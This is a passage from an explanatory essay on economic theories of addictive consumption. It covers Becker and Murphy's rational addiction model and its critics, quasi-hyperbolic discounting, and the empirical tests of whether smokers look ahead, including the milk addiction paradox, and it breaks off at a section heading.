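# Rational addiction, present bias and cue-triggered mistakes: three models of addictive consumption

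## What addictive choice looks like and what has to be explained

Economists use "addiction" to mean a pattern of consumption in which past use of a good changes how much a person wants it now. The usual examples are cigarettes, alcohol, heroin and cocaine, though some economists include eating and other everyday habits. Economists normally infer what people want from what they buy, but this is hard to do with addiction because many smokers say they would rather not smoke, quit for a while, and then start again. Since Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published their theory of "rational addiction" in 1988, economists have disagreed about whether such a person is following a consistent plan, failing to follow one, misjudging her future cravings, or making a mistake. The disagreement affects policy because a government that taxes cigarettes has to decide whether the tax should protect only the people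 around smokers or smokers as well.

Americans spent more than $150 billion on tobacco, alcohol and the main illegal drugs in 1999, according to *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002). Smoking has become much less common since then. Preliminary federal survey results put the adult smoking rate in the United States at 9.1 per cent in 2025, down from 42.4 per cent in 1965, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an advocacy group.

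Bernheim and Rangel, two economists then at Stanford, argued that any economic theory of addiction has to account for eight patterns of behaviour, drawn from neuroscience, psychology, epidemiology, sociology and economics. Their list is a convenient statement of what needs explaining, but it is not neutral, because they were defending their own theory and a few of the patterns fit it better than they fit rival theories.

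### Wanting to quit and managing it

The first pattern to explain is that addicts often stop for a while but seldom for good. Bernheim and Rangel report that 70 per cent of American smokers wanted to quit completely in 2000 and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months.

Newer figures show more success, but far more smokers still try to quit than succeed. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, used a 2022 household survey of 27,651 American adults. Of those who smoked, 67.7 per cent wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent had tried in the past year, but only 8.8 per cent had succeeded, which meant staying off cigarettes for at least six months. *Increase successful quit attempts in adults who smoke*, from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, reports that the success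 rate rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 11.4 per cent in 2024. The share of smokers who tried to quit hardly changed over the same period, from 56.0 to 54.9 per cent.

These success rates include people who never tried to quit, because ODPHP divides the number of people who last smoked between six months and a year ago by the number of current smokers plus everyone who quit within the year. Dividing the success rate by the share who tried suggests that roughly 15 in 100 people who tried succeeded in 2020, and 21 in 100 in 2024. British figures may be similar. Drink and Drugs News' *More than a million people quit smoking last year* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of smokers tried to stop in 2025, with "29 per cent quitting successfully", but doesn't give the base of the second figure. If it refers to those who tried, about a tenth of British smokers quit that year.

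The quit rate for a single year also understates how many smokers eventually quit. Among living American adults who ever smoked, 65 per cent had quit by 2024, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). So a good theory has to predict that most attempts fail but most people eventually succeed.

In the 2022 survey, the wish to quit was about as common among smokers without a high school diploma (64.3 per cent) as among those with a graduate degree (67.8 per cent), but the rate of recent success was 4.0 per cent in the first group and 16.8 per cent in the second. Attempts to quit also rose with education, which explains part of the difference in success but not all of it. The share of smokers who say they want to quit explains little of it.

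VanFrank and colleagues warn that their respondents may have given the answer that sounds respectable, and no laboratory test checked who had really stopped. Someone who trusts purchases over words could argue that the 67.7 per cent who said they wanted to quit were just talking. The half who tried are harder to dismiss, since a day without cigarettes is unpleasant for a smoker. But as Bernheim and Rangel point out, what a relapse shows depends on what the smoker means by quitting "completely". If she means in all circumstances, her relapse shows that she did not follow her plan, but if she tacitly makes an exception for very bad days, she could relapse and still be a consistent planner.

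### Cues, tolerance and self-control

Cravings and relapse follow cues, the sights, places, smells and moods that past use has linked to the substance. Treatment programmes therefore advise recovering addicts to move house, or at least to stay away from the places where they used to take the drug. A small taste of the drug also makes relapse much more likely, which researchers call priming. The best-known evidence on cues concerns American soldiers who came home from Vietnam addicted to heroin or opium. They relapsed far less often than other young male addicts of the same period, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this was because they encountered fewer reminders of the drug at home. That is plausible, but the veterans had also taken up the drug in a war, and they may have differed from addicts at home in other ways or found heroin harder to get.

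Addicts also keep using a drug even as they enjoy it less. With most addictive drugs, long use weakens the effect of a given dose, so the user needs more for the same high. There are exceptions, such as cocaine, which can become more pleasurable over the course of a binge. But the general tendency is well documented, and some addicts say they keep using to try to recover a high they remember, often without success.

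What addicts say about their own choices is more contentious. They often describe themselves as powerless, and Alcoholics Anonymous begins its twelve steps with that admission. They call past use a mistake even when they have learned nothing new since, they expect to make the same mistake again, and sometimes they call it a mistake while they are doing it. Bernheim and Rangel cite a description of a heroin user who knew, as he rushed out to buy the drug, that doing so was disastrous. They hold that no earlier economic theory can accommodate this, because in each of those theories people always do what seems best to them at the time. The argument is valid, but it depends on the testimony being accurate, and a person who has just relapsed has reasons to say that something overpowered her even if nothing did.

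Addicts respond to incentives, which is evidence against the view that they are helpless. They cut back when prices rise and when they learn about harms, and many observers credit public health campaigns with part of the fall in American smoking. Some also cut back before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found that cigarette consumption fell after American states had enacted a tax increase but before it took effect. This evidence rules out any theory in which incentives have no effect on addicts' use, but it does much less to separate the remaining theories, because nearly all of them allow for a response to price.

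Addicts also try to restrict their future use in advance. Some check into rehabilitation centres. Others take medicines that make later use unpleasant or pointless. Disulfiram stops the liver from processing alcohol normally, so that a drink makes the person ill, and naltrexone blocks the brain receptors through which heroin produces its high. Methadone also dulls the effect of heroin, but it gives a mild high of its own, so a heroin user might take it as a substitute without wanting to restrict her later choices.

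Attention affects addictive choices even when it adds no information. A recovering addict who has a craving is less likely to give in, at least for a time, if someone reminds her of consequences she already knows about. People who have been sober for years still go to Alcoholics Anonymous, even though they hear nothing new there. This pattern has the weakest support of the eight. Bernheim and Rangel rely on detailed accounts of addicts' experiences and on professionals' impressions, and they concede that objective tests of how well twelve-step programmes work are not available. The meetings also offer company, which may be why people keep going.

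The last pattern is that consumption varies across substances and people. People drink coffee every day and rarely seek treatment for it, whereas cocaine users binge, and some check into clinics. Even the same chemical can lead to different habits. Crack, a smokable form of cocaine, is cheaper and acts faster than powder cocaine, and its users take it more often. Most people who experiment with drugs never become addicted, so a theory should not treat addiction as the normal result of trying a drug.

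### The terms the models share

In most of the models, past consumption affects current consumption through a stock, S, a running total of earlier use that wears off with time. The share that wears off each period is the depreciation rate, d. If d is 0.1 and a smoker with a stock of 20 stops, the stock falls to 18 in the next period and 16.2 in the one after.

Past use affects a person in two ways. Reinforcement means that the more she has used in the past, the more she wants to use now. Tolerance means that the more she has used, the less satisfaction she gets from the same amount. Both can hold at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose a light smoker's evening is worth 10 to her without a cigarette and 12 with one, while a heavy smoker's evening is worth 2 without and 7 with. The heavy smoker is worse off either way, which is tolerance, but a cigarette adds 5 to her evening and only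 2 to the light smoker's, which is reinforcement.

Bernheim and Rangel object that the earlier theories clash with the evidence on tolerance, since all of them assume that past use raises the extra satisfaction from a further dose. The example suggests a partial answer, because a smoker's overall satisfaction can fall while the gain from each cigarette grows, as long as going without gets worse faster than smoking does. The objection holds if the gain itself shrinks. Reports of a fading high don't show whether it does, because they seldom separate the pleasure of the drug from the relief of no longer missing it.

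The models also need a rule for weighing the present against the future. In the standard rule, exponential discounting, a person at time t values her future as

Uₜ = uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …

where u is her satisfaction in each period and δ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1. Each period counts for δ times as much as the one before it, whether the two periods are today and tomorrow or two days next month. As a result she is time consistent: the mere arrival of the day gives her no reason to drop a plan she made earlier for the same circumstances.

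Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one number, β, between 0 and 1:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

When β is 1, this is the exponential rule again. When β is below 1, the person has a present bias, meaning she gives the current period extra weight over all later ones. If β is 0.7 and δ is 1, then when she decides whether to smoke tonight, she counts tonight's pleasure in full and tomorrow's harm at 70 per cent. The day before, she counted both at 70 per cent because both lay in the future. Her plan a day ahead can therefore differ from what she does when the time comes, even though her tastes are the same and she has learned nothing new.

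A present-biased person is naive if she does not know that she will be present-biased in future, and so expects to carry out her plans. She is sophisticated if she does know, and she may then look for a commitment device, which is anything a person takes up to restrict or penalise her own later choices. Disulfiram is a clear example. Someone who discounts exponentially and correctly foresees her own tastes has no use for such a device, and a naive person sees no need for one. Demand for commitment is therefore evidence that a person is neither of these types, though a lack of demand proves little.

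### One smoker, four explanations

An invented smoker helps show how the explanations differ. She passes a shop that sells cigarettes on her way home, and she smokes on 8 evenings out of 10. When asked a day ahead whether she wants a cigarette for the next evening, she says yes only 2 times in 10.

Each of the four explanations can accommodate both numbers, and they disagree about which of the two shows what she really wants.

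On the rational addiction account, she smokes because on most evenings the benefit she gets from a cigarette outweighs all its drawbacks, including future harm. Her answers a day ahead either have no consequences, and so need not reflect her preferences, or are forecasts that turn out wrong because of the evening's circumstances.

If she has a present bias, she sincerely plans not to smoke while both the pleasure and the harm are still to come, but she abandons the plan at the shop because the pleasure is now immediate and the harm is not.

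If she has projection bias, she overestimates how similar her future tastes will be to her present ones. She then says no because she feels little craving when asked and doesn't foresee how strong it will be the next evening.

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, the sight of the shop can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she smokes regardless of what she prefers. Many of her cigarettes are therefore mistakes by her own standards.

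## Rational addiction: consuming an addictive good by a consistent plan

Rational addiction theory treats a regular smoker as carrying out a plan. She knows that a cigarette tonight will harm her health and make her want cigarettes more next month, and her plan allows for both. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational in this sense. The addict looks ahead, her underlying preferences stay the same, and she keeps to her plan unless her circumstances change.

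Becker had already introduced a model of rational addiction with George Stigler in 1977, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), and Laurence Iannaccone developed it in the 1980s. Becker and Murphy kept the 1977 article's distinction between harmful addictions, in which past use lowers a person's satisfaction or earnings, and beneficial ones, in which it raises them. Their examples of addictive goods therefore include jogging and religion as well as heroin. Their main addition was an account of unstable consumption, which they used to explain abrupt quitting and the lasting effects of short periods of stress.

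### The full price of a cigarette

In the model, a person's satisfaction at any moment is

u = u(y, c, S)

where c is her current use of the addictive good, y is her spending on everything else, and S is her stock of past consumption. The stock changes according to

rate of change of S = c − dS

where d is the depreciation rate. Becker and Murphy treat time as continuous, which means that with d at 0.5 a year, a smoker who stops loses 39 per cent of her stock in the first year and not exactly half. They also let her spend money to run the stock down faster, which could stand for paying for treatment.

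The function u never changes. If a smoker wants more cigarettes than she did five years ago, it is because S has grown, and in the model this doesn't count as a change in her preferences.

She chooses c and y over her whole life to get the most satisfaction she can afford, taking into account that a larger stock may also reduce her earnings. She discounts exponentially in continuous time, weighting satisfaction t years from now by e^(−σt), where σ is her rate of time preference. If σ is 0.05, satisfaction a year from now counts for 95 per cent as much as satisfaction now, and if σ is 0.5, it counts for 61 per cent.

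A forward-looking smoker compares the benefit of one more unit with its full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. If each unit of stock does a constant h dollars of harm a year, the full price is

p + h/(σ + d)

where p is the market price. Suppose that p is $5, h is $1 and d is 0.5. The full price is $6.82 for a patient person with σ at 0.05, and $6.00 for an impatient one with σ at 0.5. Impatience makes a harmful good cheaper, and so does a stock that wears off quickly. For a beneficial good the future effect is a gain that lowers the full price, and impatience makes the good dearer. Becker and Murphy conclude that drug addicts tend to be people who care mostly about the present, while joggers and religious people tend to care more about the future.

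### When use today raises use tomorrow

Reinforcement means that another cigarette becomes more attractive as the stock of past consumption grows. The harm from adding to the stock may also grow, which raises the full price, so consumption rises with the stock only if the attraction grows faster than the full price. This is adjacent complementarity, and Becker and Murphy define a good as potentially addictive for a person when it holds.

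To get an exact condition, they approximate satisfaction with a quadratic function. Three of its coefficients matter here. α_cc is negative and measures how quickly extra use becomes less rewarding at a given moment. α_SS is negative and measures how quickly the harm from an extra unit of stock grows as the stock gets larger. α_cS measures reinforcement, the amount by which a unit of stock raises the benefit from a unit of current use. Adjacent complementarity holds when

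(σ + 2d)α_cS > −α_SS

Reinforcement is on the left of the condition and growing harm is on the right. A larger σ makes the condition easier to meet because the smoker gives less weight to future harm, and a larger d does so because the harm fades sooner. Whether a good is addictive therefore depends on the person as well as the substance. For example, suppose d is 0.5, α_SS is −0.5 and α_cS is 0.4. For a patient person with σ at 0.05, the left side is 0.42, which is below 0.5, so the good is not addictive. For an impatient person with σ at 0.5, the left side is 0.60, so the same good is addictive.

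The model sets no upper limit on σ, the rate of time preference. Someone who ignores the future entirely still counts as rational, and Becker and Murphy admit that this is a weak concept of rationality. They suggest that a high σ need not reflect carelessness, since a person with few years left to live has less future to weigh. Even so, their definition of "rational" addiction allows people to give too little weight to later harm, which is a large part of what most people would call irrational about addiction.

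### Stable and unstable consumption

A steady state is a level of use that exactly replaces the stock that wears off, so that c = dS. Whether a person returns to her steady state after a disturbance depends on the sign of

B = d(σ + d) + α_SS/α_cc + (σ + 2d)α_cS/α_cc

The first two terms are positive and pull her back toward the steady state. Because α_cc is negative, the last term is negative when there is reinforcement, and it pushes her further away. The steady state is stable if B is positive and unstable if B is negative.

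Over time, her distance from the steady state grows or shrinks at the rate

λ = (σ − √(σ² + 4B))/2

The example below uses the invented values α_cc = −1, α_SS = −0.5, α_cS = 0.7 and d = 0.5. It sets the interest rate equal to σ, as Becker and Murphy do for simplicity, and compares two people who differ in their patience.

| | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (σ + 2d)α_cS, which must exceed 0.5 for addiction | 0.735 | 1.05 |
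| B | 0.275 + 0.5 − 0.735 = 0.04 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.05 = −0.05 |
| λ | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Distance from the steady state | shrinks by 16% a year | grows by 15% a year |

The good is addictive for both people, but only the patient person returns to a steady state after a disturbance. Suppose each has a steady state at a stock of 20, which takes 10 units of use a year to maintain. (The terms of the function that set this level, including the price, can differ between them.) If the stock rises to 30, maintaining it would take 15 units a year. The patient person uses only 13.2, so her stock drifts back towards 20. The impatient person uses 16.4, so her stock keeps growing. If the stock starts at 10, the patient person's use climbs back towards 10 units a year and the impatient person's use dwindles. With these coefficients B equals 0.05 − 0.2σ, so the steady state changes from stable to unstable at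 σ = 0.25.

Becker and Murphy assume that reinforcement weakens as the stock gets large, which keeps consumption from growing forever. There can then be two steady states, an unstable lower one and a stable higher one. People who start below the lower one drift towards abstinence, and people who start above it drift up to heavy use. Few people stay at light use for long, so a chart of consumption across the population has two humps, one near zero and one at a high level. Becker and Murphy say that cigarettes and cocaine show this pattern, and that alcohol shows it less clearly because many drinkers are not addicted.

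The unstable steady state also explains how a short episode can have permanent effects. A teenager under pressure from friends, or a soldier under fire, may temporarily want a drug more and use enough to cross the threshold. When the pressure ends, she has too large a stock to drift back to abstinence. Becker and Murphy apply this to the Vietnam veterans who stayed addicted or moved from drugs to alcohol. Bernheim and Rangel use the lack of cues at home to explain why other veterans recovered, so both accounts could be true.

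### Cold turkey, binges and prices

When reinforcement is strong enough, current use no longer varies smoothly with the stock. In the worked example this would happen if α_cS rose from 0.7 to 0.8, because the satisfaction function would no longer be concave (α_cS² would exceed α_cc × α_SS). There is then a critical stock, above which a person expects to use heavily in future, making heavy use worthwhile now, and below which she expects to stop, making use now hardly worthwhile. If a price rise or a health scare leaves a heavy user below the critical stock, her use can drop to zero at once. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only by "cold turkey", and that an addict can rationally accept severe short-term pain for a larger long-term gain.

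Becker and Murphy explain failed attempts to quit as experiments. A smoker tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and keeps smoking until she finds a method that makes stopping bearable. They compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but hasn't managed it. On this reading, smokers who tell surveys that they want to quit mean they would stop if stopping became easier. This account is consistent with a low success rate, provided that smokers know roughly how low it is when they try.

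Becker and Murphy need two stocks to explain binges. In their example of overeating, one stock is the eating habit, which builds up and wears off quickly, and the other is weight, which changes slowly. The habit makes a person want more food, and weight makes her want less. She eats more and more until her weight catches up, then cuts back, and her habit fades before her weight does. When her weight is low enough, she starts eating more again. Such cycles are possible only if the stock that encourages consumption wears off faster than the other.

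Price changes have stronger effects the longer people expect them to last. Someone who expects cigarettes to stay expensive expects to smoke less in future, which makes smoking now less attractive too. Suppose a price rise would cut use by 1 unit a year for the patient person in the worked example if past use had no effect on her, and that she is fully compensated for the lost wealth. If she knows the rise will last only one year, she cuts her use by about 1.3 units at first. If it is permanent, she cuts it by 2.4 units at once and by 6.9 units in the long run, as her stock runs down. For the same reason, an expected future price rise reduces her use now, whereas a person who ignored the future would not cut back until the price rose.

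### Learning, and regretting the start

In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts know what the good will do to them, so it is hard to see why they would regret having started. Critics had already complained that the 1977 model made addicts happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. Their reply explains why addicts can be unhappy, but not why many wish they had never started.

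Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, changed the assumption about what consumers know. In their model a good harms some people more than others, nobody knows in advance which kind of person she is, and each person updates her beliefs as she uses it. Suppose that trying a drug gives a benefit of 5 to someone who is not prone to addiction and a loss of 30 to someone who is. Trying it then has a positive expected value for anyone who thinks her chance of being prone is below 1 in 7. Some of those who try it turn out to be prone, and by the time they find out, their stock of past consumption may be so high that continuing is their best choice. They regret starting, although every decision was the best one given what they believed at the time. Orphanides and Zervos observe that the people most likely to be drawn in are the addiction-prone who believe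 that "it could not happen to them".

The learning model improves on the original and gives a reason to inform people about risks before they start. But it explains only regret that comes from new information, and the addicts whom Bernheim and Rangel describe regret their use even when they have learned nothing new. A man who has relapsed five times already knows that he is prone to addiction, so the model doesn't explain why he would regret a sixth relapse.

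*Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (1998), a later paper by Orphanides and Zervos, addresses addicts' apparent disregard for the future. In its model, past use makes a person discount the future more heavily, so heavy users look short-sighted and non-users do not, although both follow time-consistent plans. Orphanides and Zervos count it as a success that one model can contain both kinds of people. It also means that showing that addicts discount heavily doesn't refute the approach.

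### The conceptual objections

Jon Elster, a philosopher, argued in several works that Becker's theories treat preferences incoherently and do not fit the ambivalence many addicts feel. In *Getting hooked*, an interdisciplinary essay collection, Elster and Skog (1999) accept that addicts make choices and respond to incentives, but deny that addiction results from rational choice. A person can respond to current prices without having a long-term plan, so evidence that addicts buy less when prices rise, which is often treated as evidence for Becker and Murphy, does not by itself show that addicts follow such a plan.

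The economist Ole Rogeberg had disputed the charge of incoherence, but he thinks the theory is absurd for other reasons. In the model, people have precise estimates of how each cigarette or jog will affect them and of all future prices, norms and regulations, and they use these to plan their consumption moment by moment for life. *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (Rogeberg 2004) argues that economists defend such assumptions with stories. For example, a story about a stressed teenager makes one assumption seem natural, and readers do not notice that the others are unsupported.

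He also objects that the approach is too flexible. Economists have used rational addiction models to derive consumption that rises, falls, stays level, cycles or moves chaotically, and both gradual and sudden quitting. Since there are few limits on what a model can assume about preferences and beliefs, reproducing a pattern is not much of an achievement. Becker and Murphy's account of stress is an example. Their basic stock equation gives everyone who has never used a drug the same stock of zero, so they added a term that lets life events raise the stock directly. The term is plausible, but they added it to avoid an implication they found unattractive and did not estimate it from data.

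Rogeberg's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable goes too far if it is aimed at Becker and Murphy's original model, which would be wrong if smokers did not react at all to a price rise they knew was coming. The charge is more convincing against the whole family of models, because when one model's prediction fails, economists can usually write down another in the family that fits the evidence.

### Judging the model by its predictions

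Defenders of the theory answer that its assumptions matter less than its predictions. In an interview reprinted in Anti-Dismal's *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), Murphy said that the important thing was to connect the theory's predictions with its mechanics. Becker and Murphy had pointed to how smokers respond to health information. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 per cent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, and smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975. These figures are good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future. But a smoker who gives future harm only 70 per cent of its proper weight would also respond to learning about lung cancer.

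In *A Theory of Natural Addiction* (2007), the economists Smith and Tasnádi looked for the biological origins of habit formation. They judged that later studies had largely confirmed the main prediction of Becker and Murphy's model, that an announced price rise reduces use before it happens. They accepted that the model's psychology fits poorly with what researchers know about addicts, but noted that its critics within economics, who add uncertainty, self-control problems or emotional states, nearly all keep some form of adjacent complementarity. So the most durable part of Becker and Murphy's work may be their account of how past use increases present use, which does not depend on the claim that addicts plan rationally.

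Rogeberg replies that successful predictions do not support the conclusions about welfare. Milton Friedman, whom economists usually cite to justify judging theories by their predictions, warned against drawing conclusions about welfare from a theory just because it predicts well. If smokers only behave as if they were solving Becker and Murphy's problem, the solution may not be good for them, because they may actually face a different problem. Gruber and Köszegi, for example, built a model in which smokers have a present bias. They found that it makes the same forward-looking predictions but implies that the best cigarette tax is at least a dollar a pack higher, so testing those predictions cannot show which tax is right.

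The theory still has some uses. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, accept that a theory with bizarre assumptions can help economists by packaging a set of facts, as long as they draw only conclusions that follow from those facts. By that standard, a finance ministry could use a rational addiction model to forecast tobacco revenue if the model fitted past sales, but couldn't use it to conclude that smokers are better off smoking. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, still considered the model a success as rational choice theory, with possible statistical applications, but saw several reasons to reject it as an explanation of real addiction or a guide to welfare.

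Economists who write about rational addiction seem less confident in it than their articles suggest. *Rational addiction theory* (Melberg and Røgeberg, 2010) reports a survey of academics who had contributed to the literature. Most called the theory a success story that showed the power of economic reasoning, but they also thought the empirical evidence was weak. In an earlier report on the same survey, *Rational addiction theory*, Melberg (2009) found it odd that most respondents claimed the theory had valuable real-world implications when they did not think the evidence supported it. The survey's designers were critics of the theory, and contributors' opinions cannot show whether it is true. But the respondents also disagreed about what kind of evidence would validate it.

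## Testing whether consumers of addictive goods look ahead

To test whether smokers plan ahead, economists need to see whether they respond to future conditions, usually next year's price. A fall in cigarette sales after a tax rise isn't enough, because smokers may be reacting only to the current price. In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker who expects a price rise cuts down before it happens. A "myopic" smoker, whose past smoking affects what she wants now but who ignores how smoking now will affect her later, doesn't change her smoking until the price changes.

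### The equation economists estimate

The derivation is simplest if the stock of past consumption wears off completely within a year (d = 1), because S is then just last year's consumption. Suppose also that satisfaction is quadratic, as in the last section, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to the smoker every year. An extra cigarette this year costs her its price and gives her some benefit now, and reinforcement makes that benefit larger by α_cS for every cigarette she smoked last year. It also adds to her stock next year. That harms her, but the harm is smaller by α_cS for every cigarette she will smoke next year, and she multiplies the whole of this later effect by δ. Setting benefits equal to costs and solving for this year's consumption gives

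cₜ = k + θcₜ₋₁ + δθcₜ₊₁ − φpₜ

where k and φ are constants and

θ = α_cS / −(α_cc + δα_SS)

θ appears twice because the same reinforcement links last year's consumption to this year's and this year's to next year's. The link to next year is discounted by δ, so dividing the coefficient on future consumption by the coefficient on past consumption should give the discount factor. For example, if α_cc is −1, α_SS is −0.5, α_cS is 0.4 and δ is 0.95, the coefficient on past consumption is 0.27 and the coefficient on future consumption is 0.26.

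If smoking were not addictive, θ would be 0 and only the price would matter. If smokers were addicted but myopic, past consumption would matter but future consumption would not. When the stock wears off more slowly, last year's and next year's prices also enter the equation, but the ratio of the coefficient on future consumption to the coefficient on past consumption is still δ.

### Estimates from states and from individuals

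The equation is hard to estimate because next year's consumption is partly a result of this year's, so the two will move together even among people who never look ahead. They will also move together because consumption is high every year in a state where smoking is popular. Becker, Grossman and Murphy dealt with this in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994) by using prices as instruments. An instrument is a variable that shifts the quantity of interest and has no other connection with the outcome. They assumed that next year's price affects this year's smoking only through what people expect to smoke next year. They could then test whether this year's consumption moves with the part of next year's consumption that comes from next year's price. They treated last year's consumption in the same way.

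Becker, Grossman and Murphy used yearly cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985. In the estimate that Gruber and Köszegi reproduce in the working-paper version of their article, the coefficient on last year's consumption is 0.418 and the coefficient on next year's is 0.135. The standard errors, which measure sampling uncertainty, are 0.047 and 0.055. If people are going to smoke 10 more packs next year because cigarettes will be cheap, they smoke about 1.4 more packs this year. Both coefficients are positive, as expected if addicts look ahead. The response to a lasting price change was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) gives the long-run price elasticity from an earlier version of the study as between −0.51 and −0.80. This elasticity is the percentage change in consumption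 when the price rises by 1 per cent.

The implied discount factor is less convincing. Dividing 0.135 by 0.418 gives 0.32, which is equivalent to an interest rate of about 210 per cent a year. A smoker with that discount factor would choose $1 today over $3 next year. When Gruber and Köszegi extended the data to 1997, the coefficients were 0.502 and 0.183, and the ratio was still only 0.36. The theory allows any degree of impatience, so these low ratios don't contradict it. But the ratio would also be low if patient smokers only partly foresaw next year's prices, so it is a poor measure of how smokers weigh the future.

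A related shortcut for estimating the discount factor δ is to divide the effect of a future price change on current consumption by the effect of a past one. Gruber and Köszegi prove that this gives δ only if the price change is temporary or the stock of past consumption wears off fully in one period. States had announced only one of the tax changes in their sample as temporary.

Chaloupka made the first estimates from data on individuals. He used an American health survey from 1976 to 1980, with 14,305 people in the main sample, and matched each person to cigarette prices near her home. Because smokers cross borders for cheaper cigarettes, he averaged the local price with the lowest price within 25 miles of the county. With d set to 1, the coefficients were 0.486 on past consumption and 0.338 on future consumption. Their ratio of about 0.7 implies an interest rate of 44 per cent, which is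 high but less implausible than 210. His long-run price elasticities for the whole sample ran from −0.27 to −0.36, whereas estimates from the same survey using models without addiction were close to zero. He estimated that doubling the federal cigarette tax from 16 to 32 cents would eventually cut smoking by 4 to 6 per cent.

However, the survey recorded only two consecutive years of consumption, and the equation requires three. Chaloupka therefore treated current smoking as the "future" value and smoking a year earlier as the "current" one. For the year before that, he assigned people who smoked at the time the highest daily amount they had ever smoked. Many of them will have smoked less than their maximum that year, so the substitution affects the coefficient on past consumption, and therefore the ratio.

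Chaloupka also split the sample by schooling. The coefficients on past and future consumption were 0.697 and 0.050 among people who had not finished high school, and both were 0.471 among those who had. He concluded that less educated people behave much more myopically. The pattern fits Becker and Murphy's claim that impatient people are more prone to addiction, but the gap between the two future coefficients is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

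Chaloupka's results by age fit the theory less well. People aged 17 to 24 looked myopic, which should have made them respond strongly to price, yet they hardly responded. He suggested that young people are less addicted because they have built up little past consumption. That may be right, but Rogeberg objects to this kind of flexibility, since an economist could have made either a strong or a weak response fit the theory.

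### Why the state estimates are fragile

Economists applied the same kind of test to alcohol and coffee, and most of the literature found that people looked ahead. Gruber and Köszegi then went back to the cigarette data and found several reasons to doubt the results. One is that smokers could rarely have known next year's price. Of 160 state cigarette tax increases between 1973 and 1996, legislatures had enacted only 8 more than a year ahead, all of them later steps in a series of increases passed together. To react to the others a year early, a smoker would have had to predict what her legislature would do.

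The sales figures are another problem, because they record deliveries from wholesalers to shops. If people expect a price rise, they may stock up and smoke the cigarettes later, so sales could rise while smoking falls. Prices are also a doubtful measure, because tax changes account for only about 80 per cent of the variation in prices within states, and some of the rest may reflect cigarette companies responding to demand. When Gruber and Köszegi replaced prices with taxes and used the original years, the coefficient on next year's tax had the wrong sign.

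The most damaging problem is that next year's price may be linked to this year's smoking even if no smoker looks ahead. If smoking is falling quickly in some states, legislatures or cigarette makers there may raise taxes or prices to protect their income. Low smoking this year would then be followed by high prices next year. In many other areas of economics, researchers who find that a future price "affects" present behaviour take this as a sign that their method has failed.

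To check for this, Gruber and Köszegi first estimated the relationship allowing each state its own constant level of smoking, then added a separate steady trend for each state, and finally compared only year-to-year changes. The table shows the estimated effect of a 1-cent rise, in 1967 money, on packs sold per person this year, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Next year's price | Next year's tax | This year's tax |
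|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level for each state | −0.965 (0.259) | −0.630 (0.367) | −2.956 (0.513) |
| Separate trend for each state | −0.218 (0.200) | +0.420 (0.267) | −2.831 (0.360) |
| Year-to-year changes | −0.032 (0.107) | +0.282 (0.139) | −2.894 (0.141) |

If smokers look ahead, higher prices and taxes next year should reduce smoking this year, so their estimated effects should be negative. In the two checks, the effect of next year's price shrinks almost to zero, and the effect of next year's tax changes sign. The effect of this year's tax hardly changes, so smokers do respond to current taxes, and the checks have not simply discarded the information in the data. Gruber and Köszegi concede that neither check is strong, because neither can separate foresight from prices that react to smoking within a year. But if the original result were sound, it should not depend so heavily on the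 method.

### Milk, eggs and oranges

*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the standard equation to ordinary foods, and milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive. In the paper's Canadian data, milk even appeared more addictive than cigarettes, as Dragone and Raggi recount in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2021).

Consumption that drifts slowly can look like rational addiction even when nobody is addicted or planning ahead. Suppose that each year's milk consumption, measured from the average, is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random amount. The best guess for a given year is then 0.497 times the figure for the year before plus 0.497 times the figure for the year after, since a year in a slowly drifting series tends to lie between its neighbours. A researcher who read these numbers as estimates of the rational addiction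 model would conclude that milk drinkers are strongly addicted and don't discount the future at all.

Instruments may not prevent this mistake, even though they are meant to isolate the changes in consumption that come from prices. Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that the false result was still likely if consumption was highly correlated from year to year, or if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that data on total consumption over time will often be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence. Data on individual households don't fully solve the problem, since researchers who applied the standard equation to household purchase records found "rational addiction" to low-fat and skimmed milk as well as to soda.

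Auld and Grootendorst also blamed the restrictions that researchers commonly impose on the estimates. In Chaloupka's study, for example, fixing the ratio of the future coefficient to the past one at 0.7 barely changed the coefficients, but the future coefficient went from 1.7 to 16.5 times its standard error. The added precision came from the restriction rather than from better evidence of foresight, because once the ratio is fixed, any evidence that past consumption matters also counts as evidence that future consumption matters.

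### An equation with one lag

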